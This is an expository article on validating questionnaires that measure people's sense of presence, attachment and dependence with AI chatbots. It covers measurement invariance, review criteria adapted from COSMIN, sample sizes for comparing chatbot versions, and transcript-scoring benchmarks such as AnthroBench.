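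A high ratio doesn't prove that two scales measure one construct, since people who are attached to a chatbot may really trust it more. As with presence and enjoyment, a better test is to change something that should affect one construct more than the other. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues (2025) in which 89 people agreed to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment rose significantly in the first group, but dependence did not. That is some reason to keep the two scores separate, though dependence may take longer than five weeks to develop.

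Jang and colleagues' experiment shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. They gave Cure either a photograph of a woman or a picture of a faceless device, and had it present a painful experience as plain fact, as something another person had told it, or as its own. Social presence and anthropomorphism were both highest for the second-hand story and lower when Cure presented the experience as its own, but only the drop in social presence was significant. With only about 32 people in each of the six groups, the two drops may not really differ, so this result may not reflect a difference between the scales. Jang and colleagues had also excluded 21 respondents from the group that saw the device and heard the second-hand story, because many responses had arrived within a short time and looked unlike the rest.

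More strangely, students rated the faceless device as more human-like overall than the woman. The photograph may have led them to expect a person, and the scripted replies fell short. If so, a human-likeness score partly measures how a chatbot compares with users' expectations, and two versions with different avatars could get different scores for the same conversation.

### Two signs of attachment that moved in opposite directions

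Kirk and colleagues provide the strongest experimental evidence on how well one score can substitute for another. They varied how strongly Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, sought or avoided a relationship with the user. To do this, they used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations to make it seek a relationship or subtracted to make it avoid one. The settings were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Relationship-seeking versions showed more personality and simulated emotion, and confided in the user. In the main trial, they randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a setting and asked them to chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and half UK policy, and half had a version that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people chatted once and returned about a month later.

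Each week, participants in the main trial rated statements from 0 to 100. The statements covered how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished (which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress), how far they felt connected to and understood by the AI (perceived understanding), reliance, and willingness to share personal thoughts. Compared with versions of the AI that avoided a relationship, versions that sought one raised separation distress by 6.0 points, perceived understanding by 10.3, reliance by 2.7 and willingness to share by 2.5.

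Attachment peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5 and was lower at 1. In an earlier study, 297 other people had rated the chatbot on six pairs of words, including cold/warm and robot-like/human-like, and their ratings rose steadily with the setting. A developer who used such ratings as a proxy for attachment would wrongly expect the warmest version to create the strongest bonds. Length of exposure may explain part of the discrepancy. Ratings on the tool/friend pair, which both studies used, also peaked at the moderate setting after repeated conversations.

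The two main signs of attachment also changed in opposite directions over time. Across all settings, separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week while perceived understanding fell by 1.7, and both trends were steeper for versions that sought a relationship more strongly. Averaging the two into a single attachment score would have hidden both trends, showing a rise of only about 0.1 points a week. But when Kirk and colleagues compared versions of the chatbot, the two measures were positively related. One score can therefore be a reasonable proxy for another when comparing chatbots but a misleading one when following users over time.

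Other measures are also poor substitutes for one another. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4, so a first-day rating overstates lasting appeal. Participants rated the two kinds of version as equally helpful. After a month, those whose chatbot had sought a relationship scored no better or worse on measures of emotional and social health, so a higher attachment score did not indicate benefit or harm.

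The name given to a pattern of scores needs the same scrutiny as the name of a scale. Kirk and colleagues report that 23.0 percent of participants showed signs of "dependency formation", because their separation distress was rising while their liking for the chatbot was falling. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern may be an early warning of dependence, but neither rating measures failed attempts to cut down or harm from use, which dependence requires. The classification also depended only on whether each trend went up or down, so very small changes counted.

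### When the language, the medium or the model changes

The rise in separation distress came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. In the first three weeks, being sad that the conversations were finished "this week" meant being sad about a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant being sad that they were over for good. The item therefore measured different things on different dates, which is a failure of measurement invariance, and some of the rise may not reflect a deepening bond.

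To test invariance, researchers fit one factor model to two groups at once, such as people who typed to a chatbot and people who spoke to it. They first check that the items form the same factors in both groups. They then require each item to have the same loading in both, which tests whether it reflects the construct equally strongly. Finally, they require equal intercepts, which tests whether people with the same level of presence give the same answer in both groups. If a requirement makes the model fit clearly worse, the groups differ in that respect. A common rule of thumb is that the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, should not fall by more than 0.01.

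If the factors differ between groups, the scores don't measure the same thing and researchers can't compare them. If the loadings differ, a one-point change doesn't mean the same in both groups. Unequal intercepts distort the averages. Suppose voice users and text users feel the chatbot is equally present, but voice users rate "It sounded like a person" two points higher because they heard a voice. On a four-item scale, that one item raises their average by half a point. Researchers can often keep the other three items and drop the faulty one or model it separately. An intercept difference that favored text might have helped it score as high as video in Harms and Biocca's experiment.

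Researchers should run this test before interpreting experiments like the one by Fang and colleagues (2025), which Guingrich and Graziano also describe. In that experiment, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Presence scores could differ between such groups because the medium changed how present the chatbot felt to users or because it changed how they read the items.

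Translated scales need the same test. Unlike Fan and colleagues, Lan and colleagues used formal back-translation, in which a second translator puts the items back into the original language so that researchers can compare the two versions. This can catch a lost "not" or a wrong word, but it can't show whether Chinese and English speakers who feel equally attached would choose the same number. To test that, researchers need answers from a few hundred people in each language.

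An item's meaning can change with a new model version, as well as with translation. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart and didn't know whether the company had changed its models in between. They also changed a question, first asking people to choose their main purpose for using chatbots and later asking them to rate each purpose separately, so the answers aren't directly comparable. Ratings of a technical feature can also reflect other aspects of the chatbot. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version rated its memory 13.2 points higher than those with a relationship-avoiding version. Scores on a memory item could therefore rise after an update that only made the chatbot friendlier.

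As a precaution, researchers could keep a few old transcripts and have each new group of respondents rate them. If the ratings drift, people's standards have changed. But readers can only judge how a conversation looks, so this would not show whether the participants' own experience had stayed the same.

### Comparing scores with behaviour

At the end of their trials, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. The 44% who did so had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9). This is evidence that the separation distress item measures more than a habit of agreeing with questionnaires.

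Saying goodbye is also an imperfect measure, since many people are polite to machines. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. Politeness alone doesn't explain this, although Kirk and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials. On the questionnaire, participants with relationship-seeking versions reported more distress, but they weren't significantly more likely overall to say goodbye, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8 percent felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent at other settings. Some of them may have been curious or hoping for a kinder ending. When two measures rank chatbots differently, researchers have to find out why before trusting either.

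Continued use is a poor test of attachment to a chatbot. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept up their daily task. Fourteen of 65 chatbot users had, compared with 40 of 65 people who had played word games. If continued use measured attachment, people would have been more attached to the word games than to the chatbot.

A scale fails this check if its scores predict only answers to similar questions in the same survey. The other results of Guingrich and Graziano's trial come close to failing it. Of the 183 people who began the trial, 155 completed 21 days of using the chatbot or playing word games for at least ten minutes a day. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. Chatbot users who anthropomorphised Replika more also said that it had affected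 their social lives more, with a correlation of 0.52. But anthropomorphism was unrelated to their scores on an 18-item social health scale.

### What mediation analyses cannot show

Guingrich and Graziano then tested for *mediation*, in which one thing is linked to another through a third. They proposed that people who want company anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and that this increases its impact on their social lives. The estimates for these two links were 0.54 and 0.30, which multiply to an indirect effect of 0.16 (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.33). This was a little over half of the total association between wanting company and social impact.

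The trial randomised who got a chatbot, not who wanted company or who humanised the chatbot, so randomisation doesn't strengthen this finding. Someone enthusiastic about AI might both describe Replika in human terms and believe it had helped, without either causing the other. The researchers also measured anthropomorphism and social impact in the same surveys, so people who thought Replika had helped them may have come to see it as more human.

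The outcome was also a matter of opinion, since participants rated how harmful or helpful their daily task had been for their social interactions and relationships. The main score counted harm and help as equally large impacts, but a separate analysis showed that people who anthropomorphised the chatbot more tended to report help. In the word-game group, the link between anthropomorphism and social impact was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika, even though a word game is not a companion. Some of the link therefore probably comes from people who rate everything generously.

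Randomising the first step would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Jang and colleagues randomly varied what Cure disclosed. They found that with the faceless device, having Cure tell its own story instead of a second-hand one lowered anthropomorphism and, through it, intimacy and trust. Their design supports the claim that disclosure changed anthropomorphism, but it can't show that anthropomorphism changed intimacy, because the students rated both after the same session. Lan and colleagues didn't randomise anything. They used data from a single survey to fit a chain from the AI's qualities to attachment, then trust, then use. A chain in which trust leads to attachment would fit the same correlations equally well.

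### What a year between two surveys can add

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in the chatbots. All three tended to persist, and people who scored higher on any of them at follow-up tended to report lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start. Use at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being, and its indirect links, through continued use, were between −0.02 and −0.03 in standardised units. For someone one standard deviation above average in intensity, this implies well-being roughly 0.04 points lower on the seven-point scale.

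They also tested whether chatbots displace human company. People who used chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being. But they asked about time in person only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. The heavier users may have spent little time with other people all along.

Two surveys show who changed, which one survey can't, but they don't establish what came first in the year between them. The links between chatbot use, human company and well-being also all rest on answers from the second survey. Losing a job in the spring, for example, might have led someone to see fewer friends, feel worse and use a chatbot more. When the researchers replaced follow-up use with estimates closer to use at the start, the association between use and well-being weakened. We would expect this if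 unhappy people turn to chatbots, but also if chatbots lower well-being quickly.

People who returned to the study also tended to have started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who dropped out, most of whom were no longer active on the recruitment platform. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but could not correct for those they hadn't. Their intensity score also includes whether people would be sorry to lose the chatbots, so some of what looks like an effect of heavy use may be an effect of attachment, or a sign of the loneliness that led to the attachment.

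## Criteria for accepting a scale, applied to existing ones

After running these checks, researchers still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Existing standards for judging questionnaires in health research and robotics can help them decide.

### Two standards to build on

COSMIN (Consensus-Based Standards for the Selection of Health Measurement Instruments) guides researchers who review the questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) puts more weight on steps that published reviews often leave out or do badly. Reviewers rate each property of a questionnaire as sufficient, insufficient, or, if the developers looked into it but reported too little to judge, indeterminate. An alpha of at least 0.70 counts as sufficient only if there is already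 some evidence for the factor structure. Reviewers would therefore have rated the alpha of 0.911 for three mixed questions in the construction study as indeterminate.

The HRI Scale Database, run by researchers at George Mason University, uses a shorter checklist. Its *How the guideline works* lists 13 questions on how the developers wrote, selected and tested their items. Reviewers give a point for each question if the paper includes some relevant information. This makes the checklist quick to apply, but a scale can earn its point for validity with any one test, even if the result was poor. Reviewers also rate each paper separately. The first version of one trust questionnaire scores 62 percent and the second only 23 percent, which may only mean that the second paper reported less.

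### Nine criteria

The list below combines the two standards and adds what they lack for chatbots.

| Criterion | Evidence that meets it | Needed for | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named construct tied to a decision | A definition, and a written statement of what the score could change | Both | Database for the definition; the decision is new |
| Items that make sense for the product | Its users explain each item as the developers meant it, and nothing important is missing | Both | Mainly COSMIN |
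| A factor structure confirmed on fresh chatbot users | The expected groups of items appear in new people who have used a chatbot | Both | Both standards; the chatbot users are new |
| Adequate reliability for the use | 0.70 or more to compare groups, 0.90 or more to judge one person | Both | Both standards; the higher figure comes from testing practice |
| Discriminant validity | Scores differ from those for the constructs most easily confused with it | Both | COSMIN; optional in the database |
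| Invariance | Items work the same way across whatever the team compares | Both | COSMIN |
| Responsiveness | Scores move when the same person has really changed | Monitoring | COSMIN |
| A link to behaviour or harm | Scores agree with something outside the questionnaire | Monitoring, and any comparison that treats a high score as a risk | New; both standards accept weaker evidence |
| No cut-off without validation against an outcome | People above the line fare worse than people below it | Any use that sorts people | New |

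A team that doesn't tie the construct to a decision can interpret almost any result to suit itself. Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that people more attached to AI were lonelier but also more satisfied with life. If a new version of a chatbot raised attachment, marketing could call this a benefit and the safety team could call it a risk. If the team had written beforehand, "We will delay the release if more users believe that the chatbot itself wants to keep them talking," everyone would know which score mattered and which direction was bad.

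COSMIN reviewers consider whether a scale's items are relevant, whether users understand the wording, and whether the items cover the whole construct. *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues, 2024) applied COSMIN to 27 robot questionnaires and marked each of these criteria as insufficient if nobody had checked it. Coverage is the easiest to overlook. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 52 Chinese users who had emotional conversations with AI, 33 of whom described reacting badly when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them. None of the seven items on the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale covers such reactions, which a scale can miss when its developers adapt items about partners and pets. All the interviewees already used AI for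 more than practical tasks, and 45 were women, so the figure doesn't show how common these reactions are among users in general.

A factor structure found among people talking to people, or watching videos of robots, may not hold among people using a chatbot. *Quality-of-life measures and their psychometric properties used in African chronic kidney disease*, a review of questionnaires for kidney patients, gives COSMIN's thresholds for a confirmatory factor analysis. A scale needs to meet only one of them, such as a comparative fit index above 0.95 or an RMSEA (a measure of how poorly the model fits the data) below 0.06.

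The minimum reliability is 0.70 in COSMIN and 0.80 in the database. The database's reviewers advise treating such figures as rules of thumb, and the attachment anxiety items show why. Their alpha was 0.69 among 242 people, but with a sample of that size the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.75. Rejecting these items while accepting others at 0.70 would be nearly arbitrary.

COSMIN also has a rule about measuring change, which matters more when a scale is used for monitoring. The smallest change the scale can detect should be smaller than the smallest change that matters to the person. On Yang and Oshio's scale, one user's attachment anxiety score has to change by about two points before a researcher can distinguish the change from error. Yang and Oshio did not estimate how large a change would matter to the user, so reviewers would have to rate this property indeterminate.

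Discriminant validity depends on what the developers compare the scale with. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) uses Kasturiratna and Hartanto's scale to show that thinking critically about AI is different from being attached to it. That comparison was a sensible test of the critical thinking scale, but it is weak evidence for the attachment scale because hardly anyone would confuse attachment with critical thinking. A harder test would compare attachment with trust or liking the chatbot.

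Testing for invariance takes a large sample, but it is feasible. In the conference poster *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) tested five items on 5,855 people and found that the items worked the same way across sexes and school stages. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot would need the same evidence across versions, and a company monitoring users would need it across dates.

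Researchers usually check whether a new scale relates to anything outside itself by comparing it with an accepted one, or "gold standard". According to the glossary of the HRI Scale Database, often no such standard exists, especially in human-robot interaction, and Vagnetti and colleagues left this check out of their review for the same reason. Researchers can instead compare scores with behaviour or harm, such as failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, and what people do when told that the chatbot will shut down. Cheng and Yu found that attachment to AI predicted what people intended to do (standardised coefficient 0.50), but intentions are not enough because they are also reported on a questionnaire.

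Wei, Chueng and Liu present their scale as suitable for screening, which means picking out individuals who may have a problem. Their evidence on reliability, structure and invariance shows that the items work together, but not that people above a particular score come to harm. Without evidence linking scores to harm, a company might flag the top tenth of scorers even if none of its users had a problem.

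### Would any scale survive?

Critics could fairly object that these criteria leave a company with almost nothing to use. The database uses an easier checklist, yet only 5 of its 53 scales have full marks, and 17 score below half. The System Usability Scale, from 1996, scores 23 percent, the same as Godspeed. Of the 27 robot questionnaires that Vagnetti and colleagues reviewed, 24 had some test of their structure and 26 had some evidence of internal consistency, but none had evidence of measurement error or responsiveness. If every scale fails the criteria, a product team might stop measuring or make up five questions of its own, which would probably be worse than using a flawed published scale.

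The database's reviewers similarly write in *Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?* that most scales fall short of their checklist, and that this doesn't mean researchers should avoid them. Missing evidence differs from bad evidence because a company can collect it while using the scale. If nobody has tested a scale's structure on chatbot users, a trial with several hundred of them provides the answers for a factor analysis, a reliability estimate and a check of invariance between versions. Collecting more answers won't help if an item makes no sense for the product.

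Provisional use is therefore reasonable if the team accepts some limits. It should write down the construct and the decision, interview about a dozen users about the items, and set no cut-off, since these steps take little effort and need no large sample. It should draw conclusions only about groups, state which criteria the scale has yet to meet, and act on a difference only if another kind of measure, such as users' unprompted descriptions, shows a difference in the same direction. It should also set a date by which it will either supply the missing evidence or drop the scale, because provisional use otherwise tends to become permanent. Godspeed, for example, appeared in 2009, and Jang and colleagues were still using its word pair about movement in 2026.

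### Five scales against the list

In the table, "not met" means evidence counts against the scale, and "not reported" means its developers published no such test. The AI Attachment Scale here is the one by Kasturiratna and Hartanto. Its marks are based on the abstract of their paper and on later use of the scale, so a team considering it should check the full paper for other tests.

| Criterion | Networked Minds | Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire | Godspeed | Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale | AI Attachment Scale |
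|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named construct (the team supplies the decision) | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Items make sense for a text chatbot | Not met | Not reported | Not met | Not reported | Not reported |
| Structure confirmed on fresh chatbot users | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Met | Met |
| Reliability of at least 0.70 | Met | Met for 13 of 24 parts | Met | Met for 1 of 2 parts | Met |
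| Discriminant validity | Not reported | Met | Not met | Not reported | Met |
| Invariance | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Responsiveness | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Link to behaviour or harm | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Met for 1 of 2 parts | Met |
| No unvalidated cut-off | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
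| **Use for comparing chatbots** | Provisional, once reworded | Provisional | No | No | Provisional, once reworded |
| **Use for monitoring users** | No | No | No | Provisional, for groups with a bond | Provisional, for groups |

All five meet the last criterion only because none of them comes with a cut-off.

Whether to accept Networked Minds depends on its items, several of which fail when the partner is a chatbot. A team that rewords the co-presence items has to estimate the reliability again. The scale is unsuitable for monitoring users over months, because it describes a single interaction and companies that do such monitoring mainly want to know about attachment or dependence.

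Fitrianie and colleagues kept their items free of references to particular body parts, tasks or ways of communicating, so many of them should suit a text chatbot. The questionnaire is limited by its mark for structure, because the ratings came from people watching videos of someone else interacting with an agent. A developer can check the structure with its own users. The presence items are among the 11 parts with an alpha below 0.70, but this is a minor problem for comparing groups, since a study needs only about a fifth more participants at 0.67 than at 0.80. Fitrianie and colleagues also treat outcomes, such as whether a user loses weight with an agent's help, as outside the questionnaire's scope. It can therefore show that people experience two chatbots differently, but not which of the two is riskier.

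Godspeed fails because it lacks discriminant validity, and dropping the pair about movement would not fix that. Vagnetti and colleagues expected correlations of 0.30 to 0.50 between related but different constructs, but the correlations among three of Godspeed's indices are 0.67 or higher. Its high alpha doesn't make it acceptable, because under COSMIN's rule alpha doesn't count without evidence of structure.

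The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale has the clearest evidence of structure among the five. The analysis on 242 new people gave a comparative fit index of 0.992 and an RMSEA of 0.028, well inside COSMIN's limits. The link to behaviour is weak, since more avoidant people use AI only slightly less often and anxiety is unrelated to frequency of use. Yang and Oshio list discriminant and criterion-related validity among the tests still to do. The scale is unsuitable for comparing chatbots because indifferent and securely attached users can both score low, so a developer might see no difference between a version that created secure bonds and one that created none.

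The AI Attachment Scale has the most points in its favour, but some are weaker than they look. Its link to behaviour is an association with time spent on AI, which isn't evidence of harm. Its reliability is high: *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* reports alphas between 0.90 and 0.95 for the scale's three groups of items. But if each group has five items, the alpha of 0.95 for social substitution implies that those items correlate at about 0.79 on average, so they may nearly repeat one another.

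A team should also replace "AI" with the chatbot's name in each item and leave normative regard out of the attachment score, because polite users would agree with "I try to treat AI respectfully" whether or not they are attached. The team could then use the emotional closeness and social substitution scores to see whether a group of users is growing more attached over several months. Neither score covers failed attempts to cut down on use, so a rise would not show that anyone had become dependent.

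## Comparing chatbots before release

Suppose the company that makes Ruth's chatbot has built a new version with a longer memory and a warmer tone, and wants to know before release whether it makes users feel more strongly that someone is there. The company can provisionally use a reworded presence scale, because comparing two versions only requires conclusions about groups. An outside evaluator with access to both versions could run the same study.

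### Deciding in advance how much is too much

The company should start by writing down the claim it wants to make, because different claims need different statistics. To advertise that the new version feels more like having company, the marketing team has to show a difference between the versions. If the safety team wants to be sure that users won't feel much more accompanied than before, it has to show that any increase is smaller than a stated amount. Testing for a difference and not finding one isn't enough, because small or careless studies often miss real differences.

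An equivalence test avoids this. The researcher sets a margin, the smallest difference that would be unacceptable, and concludes that the versions are equivalent only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins. A team that worries only about an increase can ignore the lower side. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, the researchers registered an equivalence prediction before analysing their data. They predicted that people would find replies written in the style of a friend as helpful as replies written in the style of a therapist.

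The company has to choose the margin itself, since no statistical rule sets it, but known differences between systems can help. In the ratings that Fitrianie and colleagues collected, Alexa and the chess computer Deep Blue differed by 0.44 points on social presence, or about 0.3 standard deviations. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to behave in human-like ways often and the other rarely. The study randomly assigned 1,101 adults to chat with one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On Godspeed's anthropomorphism pairs, the versions averaged 4 and 3.25 out of 5, which the paper's statistics suggest is a gap of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. A margin of 0.3 would be about two-fifths of that deliberately large difference.

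The company should then convert the margin into points on its own scale. Random error widens the spread of scores, so 0.3 standard deviations covers more points on a less reliable scale. A company that left the margin in standard deviations could make the test easier to pass by choosing a less reliable questionnaire.

The comparison should also name one main score. The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire yields 24 scores, and testing each at the usual 5 percent level would show an average of 1.2 significant differences even between two identical versions. Fitrianie and colleagues recommend always reporting the total of all the scores, but the total indicates little about company, since the highest among their 29 agents belongs to a real fish (32, against 13 for Siri).

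### Recruiting people and choosing how long they chat

Participants should resemble the people who will use the product. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) drew on tens of thousands of real companionship conversations, whose users were disproportionately young women and people with anxious attachment. The adults in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had an average age of 36, and about half were men. A companion that makes little impression on such a group might affect its actual users differently. Nationality matters too. In *CompanionSim* (2026), where people from four countries rated artificial companion dialogues, Nigerian participants found the chatbots more likeable and human-like than Americans did. If a company tested its old version in one country and its new version in another, it could mistake a difference between countries for an effect of the update.

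Lonely people are among those the company most needs to hear from. It can measure loneliness at the start and randomise lonely and other participants separately, so that each version gets the same mix. Finding out whether the new version affects lonely users more than others requires a much larger sample. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups' increases takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall increase of the same size.

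A company shouldn't recruit children to test a product it doesn't offer them. Character.AI, for example, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in late 2025. If teenagers are allowed to use the product, their parents should consent and the sessions should be short. Researchers should tell lonely adults at the start when their access will end, since losing a companion can hurt. They should also have someone ready to respond if a participant describes a crisis.

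The company then assigns participants to the versions at random and keeps everything else the same, including the chatbot's name, picture and suggested topics. Participants should know that they are talking to an AI, as real users do, but not which version is new. A third group should use a version that the company has prompted to be as companionable as possible. If scores on the scale don't differ even between that version and the old one, the company can't conclude from similar scores that the new and old versions are equivalent.

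A study needs far fewer people if each person tries both versions in random order, because this removes the stable differences between people from the comparison. This design suits short studies of presence but not studies of attachment, since someone who has grown fond of one version brings that fondness to the next.

How long people should use a chatbot in a test depends on what the test measures. A single question and reply is too short even for measuring presence. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming feelings or a personal history, in five-turn conversations. Nine of the behaviours first appeared after the opening reply in at least half of the conversations that contained them. Evaluators can use a single conversation of 10 to 20 minutes to measure how present the chatbot seemed on that occasion, and several over a week or two to find out whether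 the effect outlasts the novelty.

A single session reveals almost nothing about attachment. The items measure whether people turn to the chatbot when upset or would miss it, and someone who first used it 20 minutes ago has had no chance to do either. Nearly everyone will choose the lowest numbers, so both versions will look harmless and the company may be falsely reassured. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial showed that first impressions can't substitute for weeks of use either. A company needs at least several weeks of use to support a claim about attachment, and should make no claim if it can't wait that long.

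Over several weeks some people will drop out, and some groups may lose more than others. In a six-week study of exercise-coaching chatbots, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*) lost the fewest participants from the group that began with the most empathetic version. If the people who dislike a chatbot leave, those who remain will make it look better than it is. The company should therefore follow up with everyone it assigned to a chatbot, including those who stopped chatting.

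After each conversation, participants first describe it in their own words, then rate the co-presence items and, separately, the items on whether the chatbot itself wants anything. The description comes first because the items can suggest ideas to participants. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of participants mentioned things like consciousness, morality or a soul without being prompted. Attachment and dependence items belong at the start and end of the longer study.

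### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With those conventions, the number of people needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the difference, measured in standard deviations. For a true difference of 0.3 and a perfect measure, that is 15.7 / 0.09, or about 174 people per group.

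No questionnaire is perfect. Random error leaves the gap between the two averages alone but widens the spread around them, so the gap shrinks when expressed in standard deviations:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

The three presence items in the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire have a reliability (alpha) of 0.67. At that reliability, a true difference of 0.3 appears as 0.3 × √0.67, or about 0.25, and the study needs about 260 people per group. The same adjustment applies to equivalence tests. The last two rows of the table assume that the versions really are the same.

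| What the company wants to show | People per group, perfect measure | People per group, reliability of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| The versions differ, when the true difference is 0.3 | 174 | 260 |
| The new version is not higher by 0.3 or more | 137 | 205 |
| The versions are within 0.3 of each other in either direction | 190 | 284 |

The assumption in the last two rows is optimistic. If the new version truly raises presence by 0.1, an increase the company would accept, ruling out an increase of 0.3 takes about 460 people per group at a reliability of 0.67.

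If the company recruits 260 people per group and the new version scores 0.05 observed standard deviations higher, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.09 to 0.19. The whole interval is below the margin of 0.25, so the company can rule out an unacceptable increase. With 50 people per group and the same result, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.38. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with the smaller groups the company can't rule out an increase well above the margin.

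Fitrianie and colleagues give sample sizes for comparing two agents with the long form of their questionnaire: 485 participants to detect a small difference, 116 for a medium one and 41 for a large one. They don't state whether these are totals or numbers per group, but the standard formula for the number per group reproduces the first figure. The 485 is for a construct whose small difference is 0.18 standard deviations, and 15.7 / 0.18² is about 485. A study of two versions therefore needs 970 people to detect that difference. A developer who recruited 485 in total would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting it.

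Those figures are for the most demanding construct. Social presence needs 357, 90 or 32 people per group to detect a small, medium or large difference. Fitrianie and colleagues calculated these differences from actual questionnaire scores, which already contain random error, so a developer using their table doesn't need to add people to allow for unreliability. But "small", "medium" and "large" here mean the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the differences among their 29 agents, which varied widely and included a television's ambient lighting. Two versions of one chatbot could easily differ by less than the small difference for social presence, 0.21. Detecting an observed difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group.

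If each participant uses both versions and their two scores correlate at 0.5, a total of about 87 participants is enough to detect an observed difference of 0.3.

### Scoring what the chatbot writes

Recruiting hundreds of people for every update is slow, so developers look for tests that don't need participants. Ibrahim and colleagues built one such test, AnthroBench, which scores a chatbot's messages for human-like behaviour. A language model plays a user and opens 960 conversations covering friendship, life coaching, career advice and everyday planning. After five turns, three other models label each of the chatbot's messages for 13 behaviours, such as claiming to have a body or expressing empathy, and a behaviour counts if at least two of them detect it. AnthroBench measures a fourteenth behaviour, the use of words like "I" and "my", by counting the words.

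In four chatbots from 2024, the most common behaviours were relationship-building ones, such as affirming the user's feelings, followed by using first-person pronouns. These behaviours appeared most in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The model judges agreed with human labellers about as well as the labellers agreed with one another, so the scores are a fair record of what the chatbots wrote.

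The experiment with 1,101 people is the best evidence that these behaviours affect how users feel about a chatbot. Participants rated the more human-like version higher on Godspeed and were more likely to describe it in language that fits a person. This supports the benchmark, but the two versions differed on all the behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A company might halve its chatbot's use of "I" without changing anyone's impression of it. Smaller differences, like those between successive releases, remain untested. Godspeed also can't separate human-likeness from liking, so the higher ratings might partly mean that people preferred the friendlier version. The experiment didn't measure presence or attachment.

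Users' ratings also respond to behaviour that such a benchmark doesn't score. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), increasing a model's warmth from minimal to moderate raised ratings of its warmth by 1.75 points, and increasing its competence from minimal to moderate raised the same ratings by 1.1 points. An update that only improves a chatbot's answers could therefore make it feel warmer. AnthroBench also covers only the content of the text, and a new voice could increase presence without changing that content.

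Other benchmarks measure different things, and their names can be misleading. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) sends a chatbot 368 prompts based on psychological theory and users' accounts, and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-maintaining ones in all the models tested. Liu and colleagues score how well a companion supports people, including whether it challenges them when it should. Role-play chatbots are the most immersive but came near the bottom of their ranking of 28 systems, so a company that used the ranking as a proxy for presence might get the order backwards.

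Transcript scores are most useful during development, when a team can run them on every build and notice, for example, that the chatbot has started claiming to have had a childhood. The company may want to forbid such claims regardless of how users feel about them. A jump in the scores is a good reason to run a human study, but unchanged scores don't justify skipping one.

### Simulated users and language models as raters

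These benchmarks depend on how realistic the simulated users are. Crowdworkers rated AnthroBench's simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 3.47 for the chatbots it talked to. The rating suggests that it writes convincingly, but it may still behave differently from Ruth. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated and real customers in customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite, volunteered everything the chatbot needed and never showed real frustration. Chatbots completed up to 77.8 percent of tasks with simulated customers and 63.6 percent with real ones. A simulated companion user who is always forthcoming would probably make any chatbot seem like good company.

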